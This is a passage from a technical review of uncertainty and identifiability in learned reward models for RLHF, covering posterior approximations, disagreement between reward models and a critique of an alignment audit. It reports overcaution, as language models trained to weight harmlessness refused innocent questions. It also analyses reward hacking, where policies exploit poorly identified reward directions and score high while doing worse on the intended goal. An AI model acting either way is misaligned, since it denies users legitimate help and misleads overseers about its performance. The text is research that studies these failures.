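
where θ* is a set of trained weights, z is usually a vector of 200 numbers, and A is a fixed matrix whose columns are the directions in which the weights may move. To obtain A, they train the network briefly on eight comparisons, save 200 versions of the weights along the way and extract the main directions in which these versions differ.

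Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a normal distribution over z and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. For each new comparison, the filter approximates the predicted win probability as a linear function of z, moves the mean according to the prediction error and reduces the variance. Each update uses only the latest comparison, so the method doesn't retrain on earlier ones. The filter treats the label as a measurement with normal noise of variance 0.07. When both options are equally likely to be chosen, the label's variance is 0.25, so the filter treats such a comparison as at least 3.6 times as informative as the Bradley–Terry model implies.

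The method chooses the next comparison Q by maximizing the information gain,

H(y | Q) − average over θ of H(y | θ, Q).

The first term is the entropy of the label when the weights are unknown, and the second is the entropy that would remain if they were known. For example, suppose the heads (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally plausible. For a better but shorter answer, the heads predict win probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the information gain is 0.33 nats. For a better and longer answer, both predict 88%, so the gain is zero. It is also zero if both heads predict 50%.

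Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 control tasks, such as walking robots and mazes. Each run used 60 chosen comparisons, and most labels were synthetic. They used the normalised area under the learning curve to measure how quickly the likelihood of held-out preferences improved.

| Method | Gain from choosing comparisons rather than drawing them at random | Lead of PreferenceEKF over the method |
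|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Sampling of the last layer | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

Dropout switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble. PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four alternatives, but choosing comparisons by information gain improved its results very little. Its main advantage is speed. A run took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling. Policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well. No method fitted the preferences well when the labels came from many real people. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators disagreed, which a distribution with a single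 peak can't represent. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a language model.

The subspace has a serious drawback for identifiability analysis, because directions that the data don't constrain can look perfectly known instead of keeping their prior width. The covariance of the weights is AΣAᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of z, so any direction outside the subspace has zero variance by construction. The reward networks in the main experiments had over 4,000 weights, so the 200 directions make up less than 5% of the total.

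The method for choosing A makes this worse. In a linear head, each training step moves the weights along a feature difference. The structurally non-identifiable directions are orthogonal to all the feature differences, so the saved versions never differ along them. Eight comparisons can also move a linear head in at most eight directions, though a deeper network can move in more because its gradients change during training.

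Zhou and Biyik also tried choosing the columns of A at random, which did at least as well as the first method in larger subspaces. A random subspace does not systematically exclude the unidentified directions, but 200 random directions out of 5,000 retain on average only 4% of the prior variance along each unidentified direction.

### Flat sets and singular models

The Laplace approximation and the Kalman filter both assume that the posterior is roughly normal. This assumption is reasonable when the best-fitting weights are an isolated point and the loss rises in every direction around it. A model is singular if its Fisher information matrix loses rank at some parameter values, so the curvature there is zero in at least one direction. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that most models in machine learning are singular and their best-fitting parameters generally form a continuous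 set instead of isolated points.

The product θ₁θ₂ from the earlier example has this property. Suppose the data determine that the product is 1, and the trained weights are (1, 1). The best-fitting values lie on a curve through (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). The normal approximation replaces this curve with the straight line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, which passes through (2, 0), where the product is 0. Samples from the normal approximation can therefore fit the data very badly. Linearising the output, as the adapter method does, avoids the error in this case, because the linear approximation of the product is 1 everywhere on the line.

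Linearising fails if the true product is 0 and the trained weights are (0, 0). As in the θ² example, the Fisher information is then zero although the data constrain the weights, so the Laplace approximation leaves both weights at their prior width and overstates their uncertainty. The gradient of the product is also zero, so the linearised method gives the product no variance and understates the uncertainty about the output. Low-rank adapters are products of this kind, with matrices in place of numbers.

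Counting a reward model's flat directions doesn't measure its ambiguity, because the count doesn't correspond to the number of possible objectives. A rank-16 adapter generally has 256 flat directions for every matrix it modifies, because multiplying B by any invertible 16 × 16 matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged. Moving along these directions doesn't change any reward. The head with perfectly correlated quality and length has only one flat direction, but moving along it leads from rewarding quality to rewarding length. The model with signed trust in evaluators had two isolated peaks that encoded opposite objectives, with no flat direction connecting them.

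The local learning coefficient, a measure from the theory of singular models, has the same limitation. It describes how quickly the loss rises around a trained model. It equals half the number of parameters in a regular model and is lower in a singular one. The product model at (1, 1) and the head with perfectly correlated features both have a coefficient of ½, although the best-fitting weights all define the same function in the product model and define infinitely many reward functions in the head.

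### Langevin sampling around a trained model

Sampling can follow curved sets that a normal distribution can't represent. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics is a form of gradient descent with random noise added at each step, so that the weights keep moving through the region of low loss instead of settling at its lowest point. Wang and colleagues used it on their reward model with 9 billion weights, to find out how reweighting the training pairs would change its biases. They sampled from a distribution proportional to

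exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²),

where L is the average loss on the n preference pairs, β sets how strongly the data count, w* is the trained model, and γ keeps the samples close to it.

The sampled distribution differs from the ordinary posterior in two ways. They set nβ to 300, although the dataset had 74,508 pairs, so the data had the weight of only 300 comparisons. They also set γ to 50,000, which is equivalent to a prior centred on the trained weights with a standard deviation of 0.0045. In directions that the preferences don't constrain, the samples spread by about that amount, however wide the range of weights that would fit. The method covers every layer, including those that produce the features, but only in a small region around one solution.

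They ran four chains and kept 100 draws from each. Four hundred draws are enough to estimate how much a particular quantity varies, such as the reward difference for one pair or the loss on a benchmark, but too few to describe the covariance of 9 billion weights. Computing the estimates, including the loss on every training pair, took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues also warn that the sampler remains biased at a constant step size, and that the standard convergence guarantees probably don't apply to singular models.

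Estimates of the local learning coefficient, which use the same sampler, show that this matters in practice. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) explains that the estimate reflects how much the loss typically increases under the sampled changes to the weights. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) obtained 157 ± 57 for a small network with sampler settings that did not transfer well to it, and 147 ± 2 for one block of the same network. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, although the coefficient is positive by definition.

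The shape of the flat set also affects which solutions the samples represent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that the sampler moves towards the parts of the set with more flat dimensions. Some of this movement is correct, because the exact posterior also concentrates around the most singular solutions in the large-data limit. So when two reward functions fit the preferences equally well, the posterior can put much more probability on the one that more weight settings produce, which may not be the intended one. The paper's proof requires smooth (analytic) functions, so it doesn't cover networks whose neurons output exactly zero for negative inputs.

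### How good are the estimates?

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same data: the two ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation for a linear head. It starts from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. It tunes each method on one dataset, then tests the reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark.

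The main score combines accuracy with confidence. Let a be the share of correct predictions, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The score is

CT/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF/((1 − a) + 0.2a).

A model scores 0.46 if it is right 80% of the time, with 50% of its predictions confident and correct and 5% confident and wrong. Two further measures test calibration. The first groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual win rate. The second counts an error only when the actual rate falls outside the upper and lower limits on the probability. A model with very wide limits would get a perfect result on the second measure, so this measure is informative only alongside the main score.

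The Laplace head had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. For two representative base models, the average calibration error was below 0.1 for the predictions and below 0.01 for the limits. Across all settings, these errors were typically below 0.10 and 0.04, but they rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter model. The size and initialisation of the base model mattered more than the choice of method. Increasing the model's size improved the score with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Methods with fixed features did much better if the base model had already been through reward training than if it had not, in which case they did worse than adapters or dropout.

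A posterior can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong about poorly identified directions, since few benchmark pairs may differ along them. The prior determines the posterior's width in those directions, and *RewardUQ*, as written, uses two different priors. It fits the linear head by minimising the average loss plus ½λ|θ|², but computes the uncertainty from the summed loss with the same λ. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the fit corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.04 for each weight, while the uncertainty estimate corresponds to one of 10. *RewardUQ* then multiplies the standard deviation it computes by 0.5 for the linear head and by 2 for the ensemble of heads, so the widths can't be read directly as posterior widths.

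Every last-layer posterior treats the features as known, and the importance of initialisation suggests that this is a limitation. Suppose that training on the 400 comparisons has merged quality and length into one feature, (quality + length)/√2. The head then has a single weight, with a posterior precision of 199. If an answer is one unit better and one unit shorter, the merged feature doesn't change, so the head predicts a reward difference of zero with no uncertainty. With separate features, the standard deviation of that difference was 0.82. The last-layer posterior therefore has the least uncertainty about the comparison on which the preferences provide the least information, and collecting more labels for the same fixed features would not change this.

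Detecting such a merger requires varying the features themselves. Adapter ensembles do this, but the one in *RewardUQ* has only eight members, and Langevin sampling stays near one trained model. Retraining the whole network from different starting points would vary the features more widely, but every draw would require a full training run.

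## Do reward models that fit the same preferences reward different things?

Several groups have done such retraining and compared what the resulting models reward. Models fitted to the same preferences tend to agree on responses like those in the training data, but disagree more on responses that a system picks or writes to get a high score. One possible explanation comes from the posterior of a linear head.

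### Why optimisation finds the uncertain directions

With fixed features, the variance of a response's reward is φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where φ is the response's feature vector minus that of a reference response. This variance is largest along directions that the comparisons barely covered. If a system picked responses at random, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel. Picking the highest-scoring response favours overestimates, which tend to be largest where the variance is largest.

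In the earlier example of 400 comparisons of quality and length, suppose the raters care only about quality, so the true weights are 0.4 on quality and 0 on length. A fitted head that is one standard deviation off along θ₁ − θ₂ has weights of about 0 on quality and 0.4 on length, yet it predicts ordinary training pairs almost as well as the true weights do. If a language model writes 16 answers in which quality and length vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the answer this head scores highest is on average 1.77 units longer than a typical one. Its score is 0.71 higher on average, but its quality is no better.

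Reinforcement learning has the same effect. If the features are normally distributed in this way, training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight β moves the average response by θ̂/β, where θ̂ is the fitted weight vector. When the head is fitted by maximum likelihood to 400 comparisons, the true reward rises by 0.16/β and the estimated reward by 0.665/β, averaged over many datasets. The estimated gain is about four times the true gain, and 99% of the excess comes from the direction θ₁ − θ₂. Lowering β increases both gains by the same factor, so the gap between them widens.

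*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of why models learn to score well while doing worse on the intended objective. Strong optimisation pushes the language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound on the error of a linear head. With probability at least 1 − δ,

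√((θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ\*)) ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here θ\* is the true weight vector, Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the n comparisons, m is the number of weights, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, λ is a small positive number and C is a constant. The bound weights the error by the covariance of the feature differences, so it allows large errors in directions where those differences hardly varied. In the example, Σ has eigenvalues of 1.98 and 0.02, so when λ is negligible, the permitted error along θ₁ − θ₂ is about ten times that along θ₁ + θ₂.

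The remaining quantity, γ, is the value of p(1 − p) at a reward difference of LB, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. If LB is 5, γ is 0.0066, which makes the first term under the square root about 1,400 times as large as it would be for near-even choices. The bound is more useful for showing how the error is spread over directions than for predicting the size of that error.

Their remedy is to be pessimistic. Instead of trusting θ̂, the developer considers every weight vector that satisfies the bound and rates each policy π by the lowest reward that any of them would give it. This works out as

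θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f √((φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v)),

where φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a reference vector and f is the right-hand side of the bound. The second term is a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. The reference vector matters because a feature that all responses share never varies in the comparisons. Without v, such a feature could make the penalty enormous even though it affects no choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

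Suppose the head that rewards only length is used to choose between two answers. One is two units longer than average and no better, and the other is one unit longer and one unit better. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, with posterior standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.10. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves −0.02 and 0.30, so the better answer is chosen. But a third answer, of average length and two units better, should get the highest reward of the three. Its standard deviation is also 0.82, which lowers its score from 0 to −0.82. Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes answers at both ends of the uncertain direction, so it doesn't identify which end is good.

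The guarantee has this limitation too, because the pessimistic policy's shortfall depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible actions in which choosing by the fitted reward falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons (n) are collected, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is a worst case and doesn't show how often ordinary reward models fail. They also note that the method may not be directly usable with a neural network, and offer their analysis as a justification for the usual penalty on moving away from the reference model. However, that penalty doesn't account for which directions the preferences covered.

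*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) makes the penalty heavier for responses with more uncertain rewards. In its example with three actions, a policy optimised on the estimates alone did worse than choosing at random in 39% of simulations, against 0.15% when it took the variances into account. The example favours caution because the worst action has by far the most uncertain estimate. The theory also assumes that errors are independent across responses. A head that overrates length makes the same error on every long response, and a penalty based on separate variances doesn't represent that.

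### Values inherited from the base model

The strongest evidence on current reward models concerns the language models they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They had each reward model score words as answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value: agency, which includes freedom, success and ability, and communion, which includes love, family and friendship.

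The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

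This comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the developers used different data and methods. The models also differ in size, with 27 billion parameters in three of the four Gemma-based models and no more than 8 billion in any of the Llama-based ones. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical preferences and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The source of the data made little difference, but more pairs reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it.

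The base model seems to act like a prior, determining the reward where the preferences provide little information and losing influence as comparisons accumulate. If so, the difference between Gemma and Llama is practical non-identifiability. Two results fit this account less well. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap from the others had not closed after 100,000 pairs. In the run with 77,000 pairs, the rankings settled before training had covered every pair once, so the training procedure, and not only the data, may have limited the change.

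Two reward models from another developer still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. That term may also preserve the base model's values, so this result doesn't show that more data stops narrowing the gap.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the base models. The reward that would turn one language model into another is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. They weighted this quantity by each token's average probability so that tokens neither model would ever write did not dominate. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all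 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they compared.

These experiments show that the same preferences can produce different reward functions. They don't show that either function is wrong, because the people who supplied the preferences may have had no view on whether love is greater than freedom. One-word answers are very different from what a reward model usually scores, although earlier work by the same group found similar patterns in longer responses. The controlled runs used the same data and settings but didn't control for how accurately each model fit the preferences, so some of the difference could come from one base model learning them better.

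*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing a better base model improved performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance can drop significantly when the reward model and the language model it trains come from different lineages, even if the reward model scores well on the benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that different starting language models did best with different reward models, and that the most accurate reward model was not always the most effective for training them. These results don't measure ambiguity in the objective, but they do mean that two reward models with similar benchmark scores aren't interchangeable.

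Even the random seed can change how a reward model scores answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2. The overall score varied by only about 0.011, but the score on one part, Ties, varied by 0.072. Ties uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. The overall score is an unweighted average of six parts, so a variation of 0.072 in Ties alone would move it by 0.012, and Ties could therefore account for nearly all the instability. But Ties has only 102 questions, so its score would be noisier than those of the larger parts anyway.

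### The same preferences and different pretraining runs

Gemma and Llama differ in architecture, pretraining data and much else. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed nearly all such differences. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning each copy five times with different seeds gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

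The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. At the largest size, accuracy was 71.4% on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on preferences between chatbot replies, with standard deviations across the 25 models of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Validation accuracy would therefore have given little reason to choose one model over another.

Eisenstein and colleagues then had each model pick the best of n responses to the same prompts. The table gives the share of prompts on which two of the largest models picked the same response.

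| Task and number of responses | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| Summaries, 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |
| Chatbot replies, 16 | 54.7% | 43.6% | 6.3% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate responses was best. Larger models did not agree more often. On summaries, agreement was 44.7% at the smallest model size and 40.0% at the largest.

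Two reward models may pick different responses that are about equally good, so comparing how they score each other's choices is more informative. The average score of a random summary was 0.67. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.88, while models from other pretraining runs scored it 2.35 on average. The improvement over a random summary was therefore 76% as large by the other models' scores. This share is the same, to within a percentage point, when picking the best of n summaries for every n from 2 to 64. The linear picture predicts this, because stronger selection moves further along the same fitted direction and increases the shared and unshared gains in proportion. Most of the gain is common to these models, but about a quarter depends on which pretraining run the reward model came from.

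The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can't explain these disagreements, because it doesn't affect best-of-n selection. Not every demonstration of disagreement rules it out, however. Banerjee and colleagues show that ten identically configured reward models gave very different scores to one answer about Superman, but a single answer doesn't show whether the models would rank answers differently.

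Reinforcement learning increased disagreement between the reward models. At regular intervals during training, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the language model and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, and fell most when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weak. It was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run.

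The decline under strong optimisation was clearest for small reward models. The judge was a larger T5 model with 11 billion parameters, fitted to the same preferences. When a chatbot was trained with a single reward model of the smallest size, the judge's average score was 1.43 with a penalty weight of 0.1 but −0.35 with a weight of 0.025. For the largest reward models, a separate language model not trained on the preference data also judged the results. It detected more decline than the T5 judge did, which suggests that a judge fitted to the same preferences shares some of the reward models' errors.

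In a more recent example, two reward models disagreed about the outputs of language models optimised against one of them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained language models to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while a second one scored them negatively. Different training data could explain this disagreement, so it is weaker evidence of ambiguity than the T5 experiment.

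An ensemble can average out errors that its members don't share. When a single reward model of the largest size ranked 64 summaries, the top one beat a summary from the original language model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from different runs raised it to 90.0%. In the chatbot experiment with the weak penalty, averaging reward models from five pretraining runs raised the judge's score from −0.35 to 1.22.

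But the members also had the same errors. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected chatbot replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly half for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are far from the training data.

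The five pretraining runs shared an architecture, training objective and source of text, so they covered only some of the functions that fit the data. Agreement between reward models is therefore not evidence that the preferences determine the reward.

### Learned rewards that fail on control tasks

With language models, nobody has the true reward to compare with the learned one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) says that limited preference data can't separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives, and cites two studies of simulated control tasks, where the true reward is known. Both studies used networks far smaller than current reward models.

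Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for a robot arm reaching a target, a robot feeding a patient and a robot scratching an itch. For each task, they used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
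|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failed policies scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones did, so failure to optimise it doesn't explain these results. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on it and −27 on the true reward, while the successful policy scored 124 and 129. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

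The network had much less information than the number of comparisons suggests. The comparisons were all the possible pairs among 324 trajectories, and labels without noise can only reveal the order of those trajectories. That order provides at most about 1,550 nats, or 4% of what 52,326 independent labels could provide. Extra comparisons among the same trajectories would not have shown what happens behind the patient's head.

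Still, the learned rewards didn't fit the data as well as the true reward, which would have predicted every label. They missed between 2% and 7% of the test pairs, so the data did contain some evidence against them. In the scratching task, the network failed even with more data, more capacity and all the relevant inputs, but it did much better when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. That failure looks more like difficulty in learning a complicated function than a lack of information in the preferences.

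Tien and colleagues examined three further influences:

- **Distractors.** In the reaching task, joint speeds don't affect the true reward but correlate slightly with it in the training data. The arm learned to spin fast. Performance got steadily worse as the number of irrelevant inputs increased, and removing them all improved it drastically. In the feeding task, removing them didn't help, because the misread distance was a relevant input.
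- **Noise.** When simulated evaluators chose with logistic noise, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong and test accuracy was at least as high as without noise, but the policies were far worse. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training states (a distance of 0.136, against 0.165 without noise) and further from it on the states reached during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).
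- **Missing inputs.** When the reward network could not observe the food, success in the feeding task fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy without these inputs still succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

The result on noise can be reconciled with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that logistic noise helps to identify a reward, because the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of all possible trajectories. With a few hundred trajectories and many irrelevant inputs, a network can use those inputs to fit some of the wrong labels.

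*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) isolates the problem in six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there end with still water, so the preferences are consistent with rewarding either the goal or still water, but an agent rewarded only for still water can stop anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of training environments but not in testing.

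With standard training, some runs learned the intended goal and others learned the spurious one. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return over five seeds was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between methods mainly to how often the reward function learned the spurious goal. Their method keeps an approximate posterior over the network's weights, picks the trajectory whose rank would be most informative about them, and sorts the chosen trajectories into a complete order. It raised the average return on the lava task to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0. It had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but with five seeds per task the statistical evidence was modest.

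Choosing single pairs by information gain, without the sorting, often gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of standard training. On the simplest task, its average return was 7.3, compared with 12.9 for standard training. One possible reason is that much of the information about a network's weights is irrelevant to the goal they encode.

### Do the models differ along poorly identified directions?

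The T5 experiment shows most clearly that preferences can fail to determine the reward function. The models were trained on the same data and had nearly equal accuracy, but they made different choices once selection moved the responses away from the training distribution. The experiments on Gemma and Llama show that current reward models similarly depend on their starting point. Neither group measured how tightly the preferences constrained any direction in the weights, so their results don't show whether the models differ where the posterior is wide. Chen and colleagues used a posterior to choose comparisons, but they reported the agents' returns instead of the directions along which the learned rewards differed.

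Reward models from different pretraining runs can't be compared directly by their weights. Each run produces its own features, so the thousandth weight in one reward head has no counterpart in another, and subtracting the two weight vectors is meaningless. The models may also differ mostly in their features, which a posterior over last-layer weights treats as known.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run offer a better test, to the extent that fine-tuning leaves their features similar. An analyst could compute Λ from the shared features and the preference data, then check whether the five fine-tuned models disagree most on pairs of responses with a large predicted variance, ΔφᵀΛ⁻¹Δφ. If they do, that would suggest the disagreement comes from directions that the comparisons did not cover. If the models disagree just as much on pairs with a small predicted variance, the more likely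 causes would be changes in the features or randomness in training, and collecting comparisons along the uncertain directions of the reward head would not fix either.

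## What did an audit based on a reward posterior find?

The closest published application of a reward posterior is an audit of language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the objective a language model had acquired in training and to measure how uncertain that objective was. They used what the model wrote and no human judgements. The inferred reward function therefore describes the language model's behaviour, not the objective the raters intended or the one encoded in the reward model used in training.

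To know the right answer in advance, the researchers trained the models themselves. They used reinforcement learning to make the output of language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters less toxic, with an automatic toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Each original model and its detoxified version then continued the same prompts from a public dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, in about 20 tokens each. In every pair, the researchers labeled the detoxified model's continuation as preferred and the original's as rejected, even if both were harmless.

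The Bradley–Terry model suits such pairs. When each model produces one of two continuations, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the first came from the detoxified model with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/β). Learning to tell the two models apart therefore reveals the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. But real training stops short of the optimum and may change other behavior, which also helps distinguish the models.

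Bou and colleagues computed the features by averaging the language model's internal states over the continuation and standardising the result. They held these features fixed and fitted a linear head with a normal prior. They approximated the head's posterior by variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The family they used was mean-field, with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

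They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round, they recorded the log determinant of the covariance matrix, which for independent weights is the sum of the log variances. They call a fall in this number posterior contraction, and treat a steady fall as evidence that the data are removing non-identifiability. For Llama-3.2-1B, they compared the result with the result of a single round.

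| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUC for telling toxic texts from non-toxic ones | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Mutual information between the weights and a text's label | 0.127 | 0.068 |

(The AUC is the probability that a score correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one of each kind.) Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space". The log-determinant can't support this conclusion, for several reasons.

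### What independent weights leave out

Like the layer-by-layer approximation, a mean-field posterior can't show that one weight can compensate for another, and it gets the widths of the weights' distributions wrong. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) analyses the case in which the true posterior is normal. The closest mean-field distribution gives each weight a variance of 1/Λᵢᵢ, which is the variance it would have if all the other weights were known. The results for the example of 400 comparisons of length and quality are below.

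| Quantity | Posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.169 | 0.0099 |
| Pair dependence (nats) | 1.42 | 0 |
| Log-determinant | −6.4 | −9.2 |
| Standard deviation of the reward difference, better and longer answer | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of the reward difference, better and shorter answer | 0.82 | 0.14 |

The approximation assigns the same uncertainty to the comparison that the data settle and the one they leave open. Its log-determinant is also too low. Because the prior variances are 1, half the fall in the log-determinant equals the sum of the two conditional scores, which is 4.62 nats. The comparisons provide only 3.20 nats about the two weights together, so the audit's measure counts the shared 1.42 nats twice.

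Fitting independent weights in a different way would replace one error with another. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove that when the true weights are correlated, an approximation with independent weights can match the variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant, but no more than one of them. The usual fit, which Bou and colleagues used, matches the diagonal of the precision matrix when the posterior is normal, and understates the variances and the determinant. Matching the variances in the example would raise the log-determinant to −3.6, which is too high.

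The log-determinant can be nearly correct even when the variances of the individual weights are far too small. Margossian and Saul consider a posterior in which every pair of weights has the same correlation. As the number of weights grows, the mean-field approximation's error in entropy per weight shrinks to zero, but it still understates every variance by a constant factor. With 2,048 weights of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the true log-determinant is about −4,706 and the mean-field value is about −4,715, an error of 0.2%, yet every variance is ten times too small. These results are for normal posteriors. In Margossian and Saul's tests on other distributions, the approximation understated the variances on average but not in every case.

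### Why the posterior always contracts

Contraction would be informative if it could fail to happen. At the optimum of the mean-field fit, however, each round raises the precision of weight i by the average of

Σ α²p(1 − p)Δφᵢ²

over the fitted distribution, where α is a fixed scale factor in the likelihood of Bou and colleagues. This sum is never negative, so the log-determinant can't rise, even if somebody assigns the labels at random. Bou and colleagues suggest that an expansion would indicate conflicting evidence or a misspecified reward. But conflicting labels tend to make the posterior narrower, as the two opposed camps of evaluators did. If the posterior did expand, the likely cause would be an optimizer that had not converged.

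Contraction also occurs when the data can never identify the reward. Suppose quality and length are perfectly correlated in the training pairs. Going from 400 to 4,000 comparisons lowers the mean-field log-determinant from −9.2 to −13.8, and the mean-field variance of θ₁ − θ₂ (scaled as before) from about 0.01 to 0.001. The true variance stays at its prior value of 1. The exact log-determinant also falls, from −5.3 to −7.6, because the sum of the weights becomes better known. So even with a better approximation, the log-determinant would not be a test of identifiability.

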